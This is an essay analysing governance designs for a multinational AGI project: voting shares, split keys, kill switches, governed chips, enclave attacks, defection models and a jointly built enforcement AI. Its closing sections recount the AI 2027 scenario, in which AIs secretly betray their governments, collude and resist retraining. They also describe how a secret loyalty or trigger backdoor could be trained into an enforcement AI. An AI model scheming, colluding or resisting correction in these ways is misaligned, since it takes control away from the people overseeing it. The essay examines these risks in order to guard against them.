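A proposal needs 66.7 votes for a two-thirds majority. The United States and the other founders have 67, and the United States and the later members have 75. The United States and the countries in good standing have only 62, and everyone except the United States has 48. Six combinations can therefore pass a proposal: the United States with the other founders, with the later members, or with both, each with or without the countries in good standing. The United States is decisive in all six. The other founders are decisive in the two without the later members, and the later members are decisive in the two without the other founders. The countries in good standing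 are never decisive. Of the ten instances in which a member or group is decisive, the United States accounts for six, the other founders for two and the later members for two.

MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision, but his draft treaty leaves this rule out. With nine founders, the rule would mean the United States needed five other founders to pass a major decision, and the later members would no longer make any difference.

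| Rule | United States | Other founders | In good standing | Later members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of votes (draft treaty) | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Two-thirds of votes and of founders (summary) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are calculated from the plan's figures and do not appear in the plan. The missing clause matters more than most of the equity. If China joined later, as MacAskill hopes, and bought all 23 points, the draft treaty would let the United States and China pass any major decision over the objections of all eight other founders, while the summary would not.

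Intelsat's first rules gave similar results. If Western Europe voted as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan as another, Comsat and the Europeans each had half of the voting power over the 14 kinds of important decision. Where the number of votes required fell after 60 days, Comsat then had 60% of the power and the other two blocs had 20% each.

The index treats every combination as equally likely, although Britain and Australia would probably side with the United States more often than China would. It also assumes that the blocs hold together. The other founders average less than two points each, but if one of average size dissented, the United States and the remaining seven would fall short of two-thirds and need votes from elsewhere. Finally, the index assumes that members vote freely, which the directors of SWIFT may not have felt able to do in 2018.

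The earlier formula implies that no voting threshold could fix the imbalance. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States can block every decision, and the other members can only choose which decisions it may not take alone.

### What the draft leaves open

The two-thirds rule may not even stop the United States from making major decisions alone. Companies can buy some of the 23 points that go to later members, but companies cannot vote. The Forethought draft refers to two-thirds of the "vote share", which suggests that only equity with votes counts. If so, once companies hold 22 points, only 78 carry votes, and the American 52 are exactly two-thirds of those.

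It could also do so on the first day. Later members would buy their equity in stages, and if unsold equity has no votes, only 77 points would carry votes at the start. The United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 percent. If the countries in good standing receive profits but no votes, as the draft's list of benefits also suggests, the United States would hold 52 of 67, or about 78 percent.

If the treaty counted all 100 points, whether or not they had votes, and companies bought all 23 available to them, the United States would instead need the other founders, as a bloc, for every major decision. Intelsat's first agreement avoided this problem by requiring 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member, so Comsat always needed some votes from other members, however the shares changed.

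The list of major decisions has gaps too. Members may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project if the project approves and they accept checks that the model cannot do much to automate AI research. Read literally, the list does not cover approving such a run or changing the limit, so the United States could use its simple majority to approve its own run or raise the limit. Enforcing the agreement is on the list, so the United States could block any action against itself. A rule that no member may vote on its own case would close both gaps.

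MacAskill's proposed treaty is also interim, like Intelsat's first agreement. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The allies would then negotiate with a host that might have had AGI in its data centres for almost five years. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived, but the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee.

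### Keys for the founders

The plan has two technical safeguards in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. Both are in the Forethought summary but not in the draft treaty. The founders would encrypt the model weights, distribute the parts among themselves and decrypt them only if two-thirds agreed.

Each founder would have one share of the key, whatever its equity. Six of the nine could therefore decrypt the weights without the United States, which would need three other founders to join it in refusing to prevent this. (This too is a calculation from the text.) With half of the computing power outside the United States, the other founders might be able to keep the model running after an American withdrawal. That would be an advantage for them and a reason for the United States to object, since it would have a majority of the votes but no veto over decrypting the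 weights.

The split key does less to stop the United States, which could copy the weights once its data centres decrypted them to run the model. The company that trained the model would have had the weights from the start. MacAskill's examples of suitable companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which are American or belong to an American company. An American contractor would be in much the same position as Comsat was in Intelsat, except that it could also keep a private copy of the model.

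### Kill switches and the host's cable

MacAskill would also put kill switches in every data centre and give the leaders of all the founding countries access to them. If any leader can use the switches alone, each founding country has a veto over the whole project, which could lead to paralysis or blackmail.

The greater problem is that the country hosting a data centre can block the stop signal. If the Japanese prime minister sends one to a data centre in Virginia, it has to pass through American cables and into an American building. If the United States has decided to seize the centre, its engineers can unplug the connection first, and the machines will keep running. Meanwhile, the United States could send its own stop signals to the data centres in Japan and Germany. Unless those countries also cut their connections in time, the switches would disable the allies' half of the computing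 power and leave the American half running.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a design that avoids this. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. Cutting the cable would therefore shut the data centres down.

The members would still have to choose how many key holders must withhold their messages to stop a data centre. Suppose the eight founders other than the United States hold the keys. If six must withhold their messages, the United States can keep the data centre running with three loyal allies. If one is enough, the United States needs all eight, but a single member such as New Zealand could halt the project over a trade dispute.

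They would also have to decide how long each message lasts. The machines would stop within a day of a refusal if messages last a day, but the host could use them freely for a month if messages last a month. Very short periods would let a storm, a cut cable or a hacker in a fourth country shut down the system. This is a serious problem for an enforcement AI, because a state that wanted to hide a training run would only need to interrupt the messages.

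A host with custody can also attack the part that checks the messages. If its engineers need a week to replace that part, the data centre is idle for most of that week, and then the host can use it. Bostrom's switch therefore delays misuse, as the locks on nuclear weapons do, but it does not stop the host from using weights it has already copied.

MacAskill thinks the United States might well reject kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. That would work for chips on the founder's own territory, but if they were in the United States, the host could again try to block the order to destroy them.

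### Investors instead of governments

Bostrom prefers a model with no treaty organisation, in which one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and people and governments all over the world can buy shares in them. If the company is American, the United States regulates it but promises not to seize it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some of the data centres are abroad, where other governments could take them over if the United States broke its promise.

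Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any new charter for AGI, and that a company could start much sooner. He also expects private ownership to restrain the host, because rich and influential Americans would own shares and would lobby against a seizure that lost them money. Multinational companies use the same method when they build a mine in an unstable country and make prominent local families partners.

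Unlike the voting rules, this puts the obstacle to capture inside the dominant member. But it works only while the owners have more to lose from a seizure than their government has to gain. Bostrom himself warns that AGI companies may be more exposed to nationalisation than arms manufacturers, because they could be enormously profitable, vital to national security and unpopular for destroying jobs. A government could also compensate its own citizens and leave foreign shareholders with nothing. Private interests can also work in the host's favour, as when the United States threatened the banks behind SWIFT's directors.

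Foreign investors might have little say in any case. Bostrom suggests classes of shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and would let anyone buy the one-vote shares. An investor with 100 million of those would have as many votes as a founder with 100,000 of the 1,000-vote shares. The numbers are only an illustration, and he would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But share classes like these would make it easy for founders to keep control if they wanted to.

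### Whether to include China

Bostrom would encourage rival powers to buy shares, and MacAskill would let China join and vote, though not as a founder with a key. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable". Belfield says countries share particle accelerators because the results have little military use, whereas the most advanced AI is a strategic asset. He also says that having Chinese staff or officials inside the project would make it too easy to steal the models.

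He proposes a partnership of American companies, the US government and its allies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would guard them. He does not expect the allies to have formal votes. The US government would consult them and then decide. The allies' influence would come from their ability to leave and take their money, researchers and chip factories with them, although he doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American protection by doing so.

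Belfield is at least candid about who would hold power. His plan gives the allies no votes, so they would have no reason to think they had control, whereas MacAskill's gives them votes that the United States can usually ignore. Belfield's objection to Chinese participation is strong for a project that builds the most capable AI, because a partner that copies the weights no longer needs the partnership. The objection is weaker for a small detector that only looks for forbidden training runs, because a stolen copy would be far less valuable.

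China would still have to coexist with the project, so Belfield suggests that the partners reassure it by sharing some safety results, giving notice of large training runs and allowing remote monitoring, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear arms. He also thinks that having many participants would make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret. That is plausible while the allies are inside the project and free to talk, but it would offer China little protection if the United States removed them first.

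## AI chips that obey rules signed by several states

States could build the rules into AI chips, wherever the chips are, instead of guarding a few joint data centres. A chip in state A would then run only computations that several governments had allowed, and the same rules would apply to chips in B, C, D and E. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for such chips, called flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the report and two companion reports, one on the engineering and one on international agreements.

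### Inside a governed chip

Each AI chip would share a sealed casing, called the secure enclosure, with a small computer called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can read data and instructions going in and out, and it can block the chip from operating. If sensors in the casing detect an attempt to break in, a separate circuit erases the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody can trigger that circuit remotely, so A could not use a software update to destroy B's chips.

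The most obvious rule is a limit on the size of training runs. Because a run uses thousands of chips, each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and attaches a log to any data it sends to another chip. The log has to list each chip's operations separately to avoid double counting. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would count the first chip's 2,000 twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000.

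An operator could also try to split a forbidden run into several legal ones by saving a half-trained model and reloading it later as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips accept large amounts of unexplained data only after a delay of months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need ten stages and nine delays, which total more than two years.

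Other rules are harder to write. A chip can count operations, but it cannot detect whether a user searching a program for security flaws wants to repair or exploit them.

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, first imagined chips that would need no outside supervision. They would enforce the agreed rules automatically, report nothing to anyone, and resist all tampering. In a talk, *flexHEG*, he pointed to an American military research project that had produced software without exploitable bugs. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that the full vision was probably infeasible, at least at first. Nobody could justify complete trust in the casings until the chips had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some of the chips. This would require a register of who owned each chip and where it was.

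In a verification agreement, the chips would have the more modest job of producing trustworthy reports of what they had computed. Governments would respond to any violation themselves, whereas under binding rules the chips would block it.

### How the members change a rule

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a procedure for updating binding rules. The factory stores in every chip the public keys of the approvers, which are the states or blocs whose signatures count. Suppose five approvers have signed a rule set that is valid from 1 January to 31 March. Someone then discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, so the five agree to lower the limit on training and sign a new rule set on 15 February. Each chip checks all five signatures before it accepts the new rules.

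Requiring unanimity keeps a majority from turning the rules against one member, for example by slowing a type of chip used mainly in E. But it also lets the least worried government decide how strict the rules are, and each additional approver makes a refusal more likely.

Each rule set has an expiry date because A could otherwise keep its chips on the old rules forever. When a rule set expires, the chip locks until its owner installs a valid one. In this example, A can still use the old limit for about six weeks after the signing. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. A shorter lifetime would reduce this delay, but operators would have to install updates more often. The chip also needs a reliable clock. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the chip measured only the time it had been running, A could leave some chips switched off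 and use their remaining weeks under the old rules later.

Because each rule set expires and its replacement needs every approver's signature, any one approver can threaten to shut down the whole system. In the last week of March, D could refuse to sign a new rule set unless the others lifted a tariff. If they refused, every governed chip in the world would lock on 1 April. If D had secretly found a way to run its own chips without signatures, it could shut down everyone else's and keep its own running.

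Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. If A, B, C and E sign an extension, the chips keep running under the current rules and D loses its leverage.

But extensions create another opportunity for abuse. After all five have signed the stricter rules, a few of them could secretly extend the old ones and load the extension onto chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips would have no way of knowing that a newer rule set existed. Raising the number of signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it makes hostage-taking easier:

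| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers who could extend the old rules secretly | Approvers who could block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a threshold of three, A needs two allies for either kind of abuse. The earlier voting formula implies that if A has two allies, no other threshold prevents both kinds. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because two approvers could press the third to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

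### Chips that go missing

The members could require every chip to report which rule set it has installed, and design it so that it can never revert to an older one. A hidden data centre would then show up as a group of chips that had stopped reporting. But A could claim that 5,000 chips had been lost in transit, and the others could not easily disprove it.

One remedy is to require each chip to have its own operating licence, which expires unless an authority renews it. The authority can let the licences of missing chips lapse, which disables any that A has hidden and takes nothing more from A if the chips are really lost. The authority would also have to prove that it had issued no licences for the missing chips, which Petrie and colleagues consider technically harder than proving that it had issued one.

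Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. This would prevent secret extensions as long as the device worked properly. However, A would presumably keep its signing device on its own territory, where its engineers could take as long as they needed to attack it.

### Votes instead of vetoes

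Rule changes could instead need k of n votes, with some states holding more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n − k votes to block a change by itself, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If a change needs seven of ten votes, a government that relied on their formula would negotiate for three votes, and the other seven could still pass the change.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would make the system similar to one that requires every approver's consent. Smaller states could act together as a single approver to have at least some influence over the rules.

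In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can also change who must sign the next one. That would be useful when a new country joined, but it makes voting riskier. If four of five signatures are enough, states A, B, C and D can sign an update that removes E from the list of signers, and E's chips will accept it. Requiring unanimity prevents this because E would have to sign its own removal.

The original flexHEG idea included permanent limits on future rules, which could rule out such an update. Engineers would need a formal language that could express limits such as "no rule may disadvantage a particular state", and they would have to get the code right the first time. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably out of reach for early versions.

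A simpler limit is a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. After a serious accident, for example, states might ban all large computations on the new chips and then add exceptions one by one. Owners would install each update voluntarily because it gave them more freedom. But nobody could make them install a repair for a security flaw.

### Computing that nobody can switch off

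When a rule set expires, a chip could fall back on a baseline rule set instead of locking completely. The baseline would always allow small groups of chips to run anything, and larger groups to run programs the authorities approved as safe. If D refused to sign in March, hospitals could keep using an approved medical model, so D would have much less to bargain with.

The members could not reliably fix a mistake in the baseline, though, because they could not force owners to replace it. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, chips would keep running it. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that major states would accept the baseline as a lasting substitute for a full rule set, since it would keep them from doing advanced AI research.

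Licences raise a similar question about who should be able to stop whom. A chip stops working when its licence runs out, just as the machine in Bostrom's kill switch stops when its signed messages run out. If one government issues all the licences, it can shut down any chip in the world by not renewing that chip's licence. Petrie and colleagues describe an alternative in which a chip needs a licence from only one of several major governments. The United States, for instance, could then disable a Brazilian chip only if China and every other licensing government also refused to license it.

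This protects weaker states from having their chips switched off, but it also gives the strongest member a permanent licence for its own chips. If every government had to sign, any of them could stop any chip. A charter could use different rules for different owners, for example by barring a government from licensing chips on its own territory while it was under investigation. A would then need a licence from at least one other government to keep running.

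### Parts made by rivals

The states would also have to trust the people who design the chips. Cryptographers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie think flaws in a physical casing could be even harder to spot. They propose an open design process in which experts from every side ask the designers to justify each choice.

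If the states trust each other too little to rely on a single guarantee processor, two rival blocs could each supply one that follows the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. A secret bypass in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside the blocs could trust the chip as long as they thought the blocs would not collude. With two processors, the security parts might add 10 percent to the cost of a chip instead of 5 percent.

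Like any two-of-two scheme, this one lets either side block it. A bloc that hid a fault in its processor could make the outputs differ at a chosen moment and lock the other bloc's chips. Something also has to compare the outputs, and both sides must trust the casing around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest several casings, one inside another, from different blocs. Alternatively, each bloc could make the casings for the other's chips, since it would want those to be as strong as possible.

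The factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident inspectors and detailed tests on a random sample of perhaps one chip in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. For a single altered chip, the chance would be 0.1 percent. Sampling therefore works fairly well against a large training run, which takes many thousands of chips. But one altered chip may be enough to steal a model's weights, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

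### What happened when attackers held the machine

A governed chip would sit in its owner's data centre, under the host state's laws and guards. The closest existing test of such a chip is the secure enclave, which many cloud companies offer. An enclave keeps data encrypted in memory, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, and supports attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about itself and the code it runs. An enforcement AI would need encryption to hide its weights from the host, and attestation to prove to the other members that the host was running the right version.

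In 2025, researchers published several attacks on enclaves that require physical access to the machine. The most serious, TEE.fail, worked on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. Attestation for Nvidia's AI chips relied on those enclaves, so the attack undermined it too. An attacker could read protected data and, on some machines, forge the signed statements used in attestation. SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Virtually every cloud service uses such enclaves, according to Ars Technica, as quoted by Georgia Tech, where some of the researchers worked.

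The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its product was still not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix. In December 2025, AMD did release protections for a different flaw that requires physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that flaw as outside its threat model too.

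Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. The manufacturers' position is easier to defend for ordinary cloud computing, where the cloud company locks its building and would lose its customers if it spied on them. In a joint enforcement system, the other members most need protection from the host, which is also the one locking the building.

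Later research has struggled to solve this problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine should endorse its attestations, so that a thief cannot pass off a machine at home as one in a trusted data centre. The proposal assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's own machines. It would help the members detect a smuggled chip being passed off as one in A's official data centre, but not if A's government ran that data centre and wanted to cheat.

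Newer products encrypt more of the machine. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts all the links among its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat. That makes spying harder, but the machines that researchers broke in 2025 also encrypted their memory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that current hardware can already protect model weights. This may be true against remote hackers and dishonest customers, but the 2025 attacks make it hard to believe against a government that owns the building where the hardware is kept.

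### How long a better casing would hold

FlexHEG's designers want much stronger physical protection than today's enclaves have. IBM and Private Machines sell four security devices with the highest American rating for tamper resistance, and nobody has publicly broken one. Petrie and Aarne still think governments can probably defeat even the best current casings. AI chips are also harder to protect because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the cooling system has to carry out through the casing.

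Other researchers think the difficulty depends on the attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects well-funded private groups to manage selective attacks on chips in their possession, but not attacks on an industrial scale. It considers the known weaknesses fixable in principle with existing techniques. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) was more pessimistic, saying that attackers with unlimited time could study a chip's design and extract its secrets.

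The effort a host state needs to bypass each chip may matter more than whether it can bypass one at all. Suppose A has 100,000 governed chips and a technician needs two hours to bypass each. The work would take 200,000 hours, or 50 days for 500 technicians working eight hours a day. The other members, who needed 40 days to notice and respond in the earlier example, would have 10 days to spare. But if A found a software flaw that let it bypass every chip at once, the work could take only a few hours.

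Inspections would help while A still admitted inspectors. If A had tampered with a tenth of its chips, inspecting 30 chips at random would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. For this to work, the casing only has to show damage, which is easier to achieve than making it reliably destroy the chip. But the inspectors would learn little about chips that A had reported as lost.

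### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would rather keep such an agreement than break it. The model has two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. U(W) is the value of winning an AI race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to defect goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state stays in the agreement if

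U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and at least 0.1 for P(doom). They base the P(doom) figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. An uncoordinated race would presumably be riskier than that, and it could also cause lesser disasters such as a great-power war. With these figures, the first two terms multiply to 1.35, so the agreement holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74.

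A state that is already far ahead is harder to keep in the agreement. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than staying. It will stay only if it puts P(doom) above about 0.17 or the other states offer concessions that make staying worth more than 1.08.

If the risk is high enough, even certain victory would not justify a race. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at P(doom) > 1/U(W), but their own condition gives 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is about 0.33 and theirs is about 0.67. When U(W) is 3, the correct threshold is about 0.67 and theirs is about 0.33, so their threshold would wrongly count some dangerous situations as stable.

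The model is sensitive to how much a government values winning. If U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is 0.1, the limit on P(W|D) drops to about 0.56, so a defector needs only slightly better than even odds of winning. The model also probably overstates the agreement's stability by assuming that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. If a government valued defeat at 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

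Each government's own estimate is the one that matters. A president who thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated will have a low P(doom), whatever the experts say, and is also more likely to be overconfident about winning.

### A secret bypass under binding rules

Binding rules can be worse than verification alone if one member secretly learns to bypass them, even though they seem safer because they stop violations before they happen. Suppose member A cheats and member B finds out. Under a verification agreement, every member's chips can still run anything, so B can start its own training run the same day. Under binding rules, B's chips remain locked. B can loosen the rules only with A's signature, which A will refuse to give, so B has to break into its own chips or build new ones while A's training is already under way.

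In the model, a secret bypass raises P(W|D), the probability that the first side to defect wins. If the other side can respond at once, this probability may be hardly more than 50 percent. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is too little to make it worthwhile. But if a secret bypass raises the probability to 85 percent, breaking the agreement is worth almost 1.15. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, as long as its reports were reliable. They add that the mere possibility of ending up as the side with locked chips might keep major states from accepting binding rules at all.

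The strongest member is also the most likely to find a bypass, since it probably designs many of the chips.

Verification is also dangerous because, if the agreement collapses, every member has large numbers of unrestricted chips and may rush into the kinds of training it had given up. Binding rules would be better if a few hours of cheating could give one state a decisive advantage or do catastrophic damage, because any response would come too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a scenario particularly plausible.

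The members could sign in advance an emergency rule set that released everyone's chips. B could then load it on getting proof that A was cheating. But whoever kept the rule set could also use it to cheat, so the members would need another threshold scheme to guard it, with enough keyholders outside A's influence to release it without A's consent.

Even without a bypass, a state that can make its own chips could leave gradually by producing chips that don't obey the shared rules, but the others would have time to notice and react. No state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the members could deliberately keep it that way.

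### How close the technology and the law are

Several parts of the design exist. Some AI chips already have secure start-up and attestation, and researchers have built a prototype that monitors a chip's power use from outside. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, proposes placing an open-source guarantee processor beneath an AI chip's memory, where it could observe the data directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists open research questions for each mechanism it covers. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* found that full on-chip governance was not yet available for most hardware.

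Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. They estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI. If chipmakers started in January 2027, governed chips would replace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Until then, a state could use its old chips to escape the rules.

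Engineers could save time by replacing an easily swapped part, such as the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme of this kind for $10 million to $100 million, starting with casings that show tampering but do not destroy the chip. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme on the American military's model.

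American export law has been an unsteady source of demand for flexHEG. A January 2025 rule would have required strict protection for model weights in some foreign data centres. Petrie and colleagues hoped such requirements would push companies towards flexHEG, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same month, would have required a way to verify the location of advanced chips before export.

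Laws like these would put useful hardware on the chips, but the United States would be the only approver. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China had hidden tracking or shutdown features, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. A state that has spent years looking for an American off switch may be reluctant to trust the same hardware from the United States as a basis for joint control.

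### Threatening to sabotage a cheater

If A breaks its chips' casings, the others need a response that doesn't depend on signatures. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe one, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing its data centres. The threat should deter states from trying. The three think the major powers are already in roughly this position.

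Such a threat needs no votes, and it works even when A has complete custody of the machine. It could also make the response much faster, because a rival can prepare a cyberattack years in advance. In the model, suppose sabotage succeeds half the time and, when it does, returns the race to even odds. A defector's chance of winning then falls from 85 percent to 67.5 percent, below the limit of 74 percent.

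Governed chips could make B's threat to attack more credible and less dangerous, because their reports would help B tell a forbidden training run from a lawful one before attacking. But inspectors need a register of chips and data centres, which would also give an attacker a list of targets, so a state that feared sabotage might hide some of its chips.

The threat also gives the least protection to the members that need it most. China and the United States might each deter the other by threatening its data centres, but E could not deter A this way. E would have to rely on a stronger state that was willing to risk a war with A. A could also make its computers harder to attack by spreading them over many sites or putting them underground. A mistaken attack could start the conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent.

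Sabotage can ruin a training run that still has two months to go, but once A has finished the model and copied the weights to several places, its rivals would have to find and destroy every copy.

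## An AI built by rivals to enforce their treaty

Governed chips can block a forbidden computation, but governments still have to judge disputed evidence and decide how to respond. Rival states could instead build an AI together and let it do both. The most detailed description of such a system is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group intended the scenario as an accurate prediction, not a recommendation. It works well as a thought experiment because it follows a joint enforcement AI from design to installation.

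### Consensus-1

In both of the scenario's endings, the United States and China have superintelligent AIs and are building up weapons against each other. The two AIs then jointly design Consensus-1 to replace them both. In one ending, Consensus-1 is meant to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. In the other, its first duty is to enforce the treaty between the two countries, and that duty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it.

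Consensus-1 gets its own hardware. Chip factories switch to making tamper-evident chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. Over several months, each country replaces its old chips in steps, under international monitoring, so that both finish at about the same time. They can replace the most important chips first, so that even early on, a country would lose a lot by backing out.

The treaty ends the arms race, and Consensus-1 would expose hidden data centres, even those of the country whose chips it runs on, so inspectors don't have to find every old chip. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a state that broke the treaty when the replacement of old chips was 30 percent complete would have to fight 30 percent of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's.

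This works less well when one side is much stronger. At one point in the scenario, the American project has five times as much computing power as the Chinese one, or 5 units to 1. With 30 percent of the chips replaced, the United States would still control 3.5 units, against 1.5 units of treaty chips on its own soil and 1 unit in China. It would lose its advantage only when 40 percent of the chips had been replaced, leaving 3 units on each side. Computing power is only a rough measure of strength, but the stronger member could clearly back out for longer. Under a fairer schedule, it would replace 40 percent of its chips before the weaker side began.

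### Tests that neither side believes

In the more hopeful ending, American diplomats suspect that China's AI is only pretending to be loyal to China. They offer to prove it if they can examine the weights, but the Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then suggest tests that China could run in its own data centres. China has older AIs build and run them, and its AI passes. The Americans reply that the AI may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at those data centres. Lie detectors don't help either, because China would not trust an American one and its own AI might have tampered with a Chinese one.

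In the scenario, the United States captures the joint enforcement system while it is still being designed. China's AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The US and Chinese AIs write a peace treaty for the public, and Consensus-1, the jointly built AI, enforces their secret bargain along with it. Around 2030, China's AI systems help overthrow its government, and countries join a world government under "obvious US control".

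In the other ending, both AIs are disloyal to the countries that built them. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The AI Futures Project says nobody can build such an AI today. It expects building one to be easy once researchers can reliably make a superintelligence follow a written specification, because the specification could be a treaty. But the states would also need to know that the training had worked, and in both endings at least one government is wrong about its own AI.

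### Whether people would stay in charge

Consensus-1 appears again in a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, where several readers objected to it. One called it an illusion that the humans would remain "the Admins". He argued that as the system grew more complex, its overseers would be unable to audit its decisions and could only ratify them. Another asked why other countries would sign, since they would wonder why the United States was giving up its advantage. A third thought the scenario overestimated how willing governments are to give up their power to negotiate.

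The first objection is convincing for the version of Consensus-1 that ignores later orders. That design protects the weaker members, because A cannot retrain the AI even if it steals every key. But the design also prevents the members from correcting a mistake, even if they all agree it is one.

A more limited enforcement AI could flag suspicious computations and leave the response to a vote. The members could then overrule or replace it, but they might still come to rely on it too much. If they have checked 400 alerts and found them all correct, they may approve the next one without checking it, and the AI will in effect be making the decision.

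### From keys to training

Once the members rely on an AI's judgement, A can gain more by influencing its training than by stealing keys. A could add misleading examples to the training data, alter the training code, or slip a change into a later update. The AI would then have a hidden loyalty to A, which no vote or signature check would reveal.

Suppose A trains the AI to ignore any data centre whose power use contains a particular eight-digit pattern that only A knows. The other members test the AI on a million simulated violations. If the patterns in their tests are random, the tests have about a 1 percent chance of including the right one.

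*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) places simple backdoors, which produce a fixed response to a trigger, at one end of a range and full secret loyalties at the other. An AI with a full secret loyalty would advance one party's interests in whatever way the situation allowed, without anyone specifying the action in advance. A narrow secret loyalty falls between the two.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that the leaders of an AI project could build a secretly loyal system that passes security tests and acts for them after deployment. *AI 2027* adds that such a system could make its successors loyal in the same way. If an AI loyal to A helped to train the members' enforcement AI, an audit of A's engineers might find nothing wrong. MacAskill's plan lets the members vote on the AI's guiding rules, but they still have to find out whether the AI learned them.

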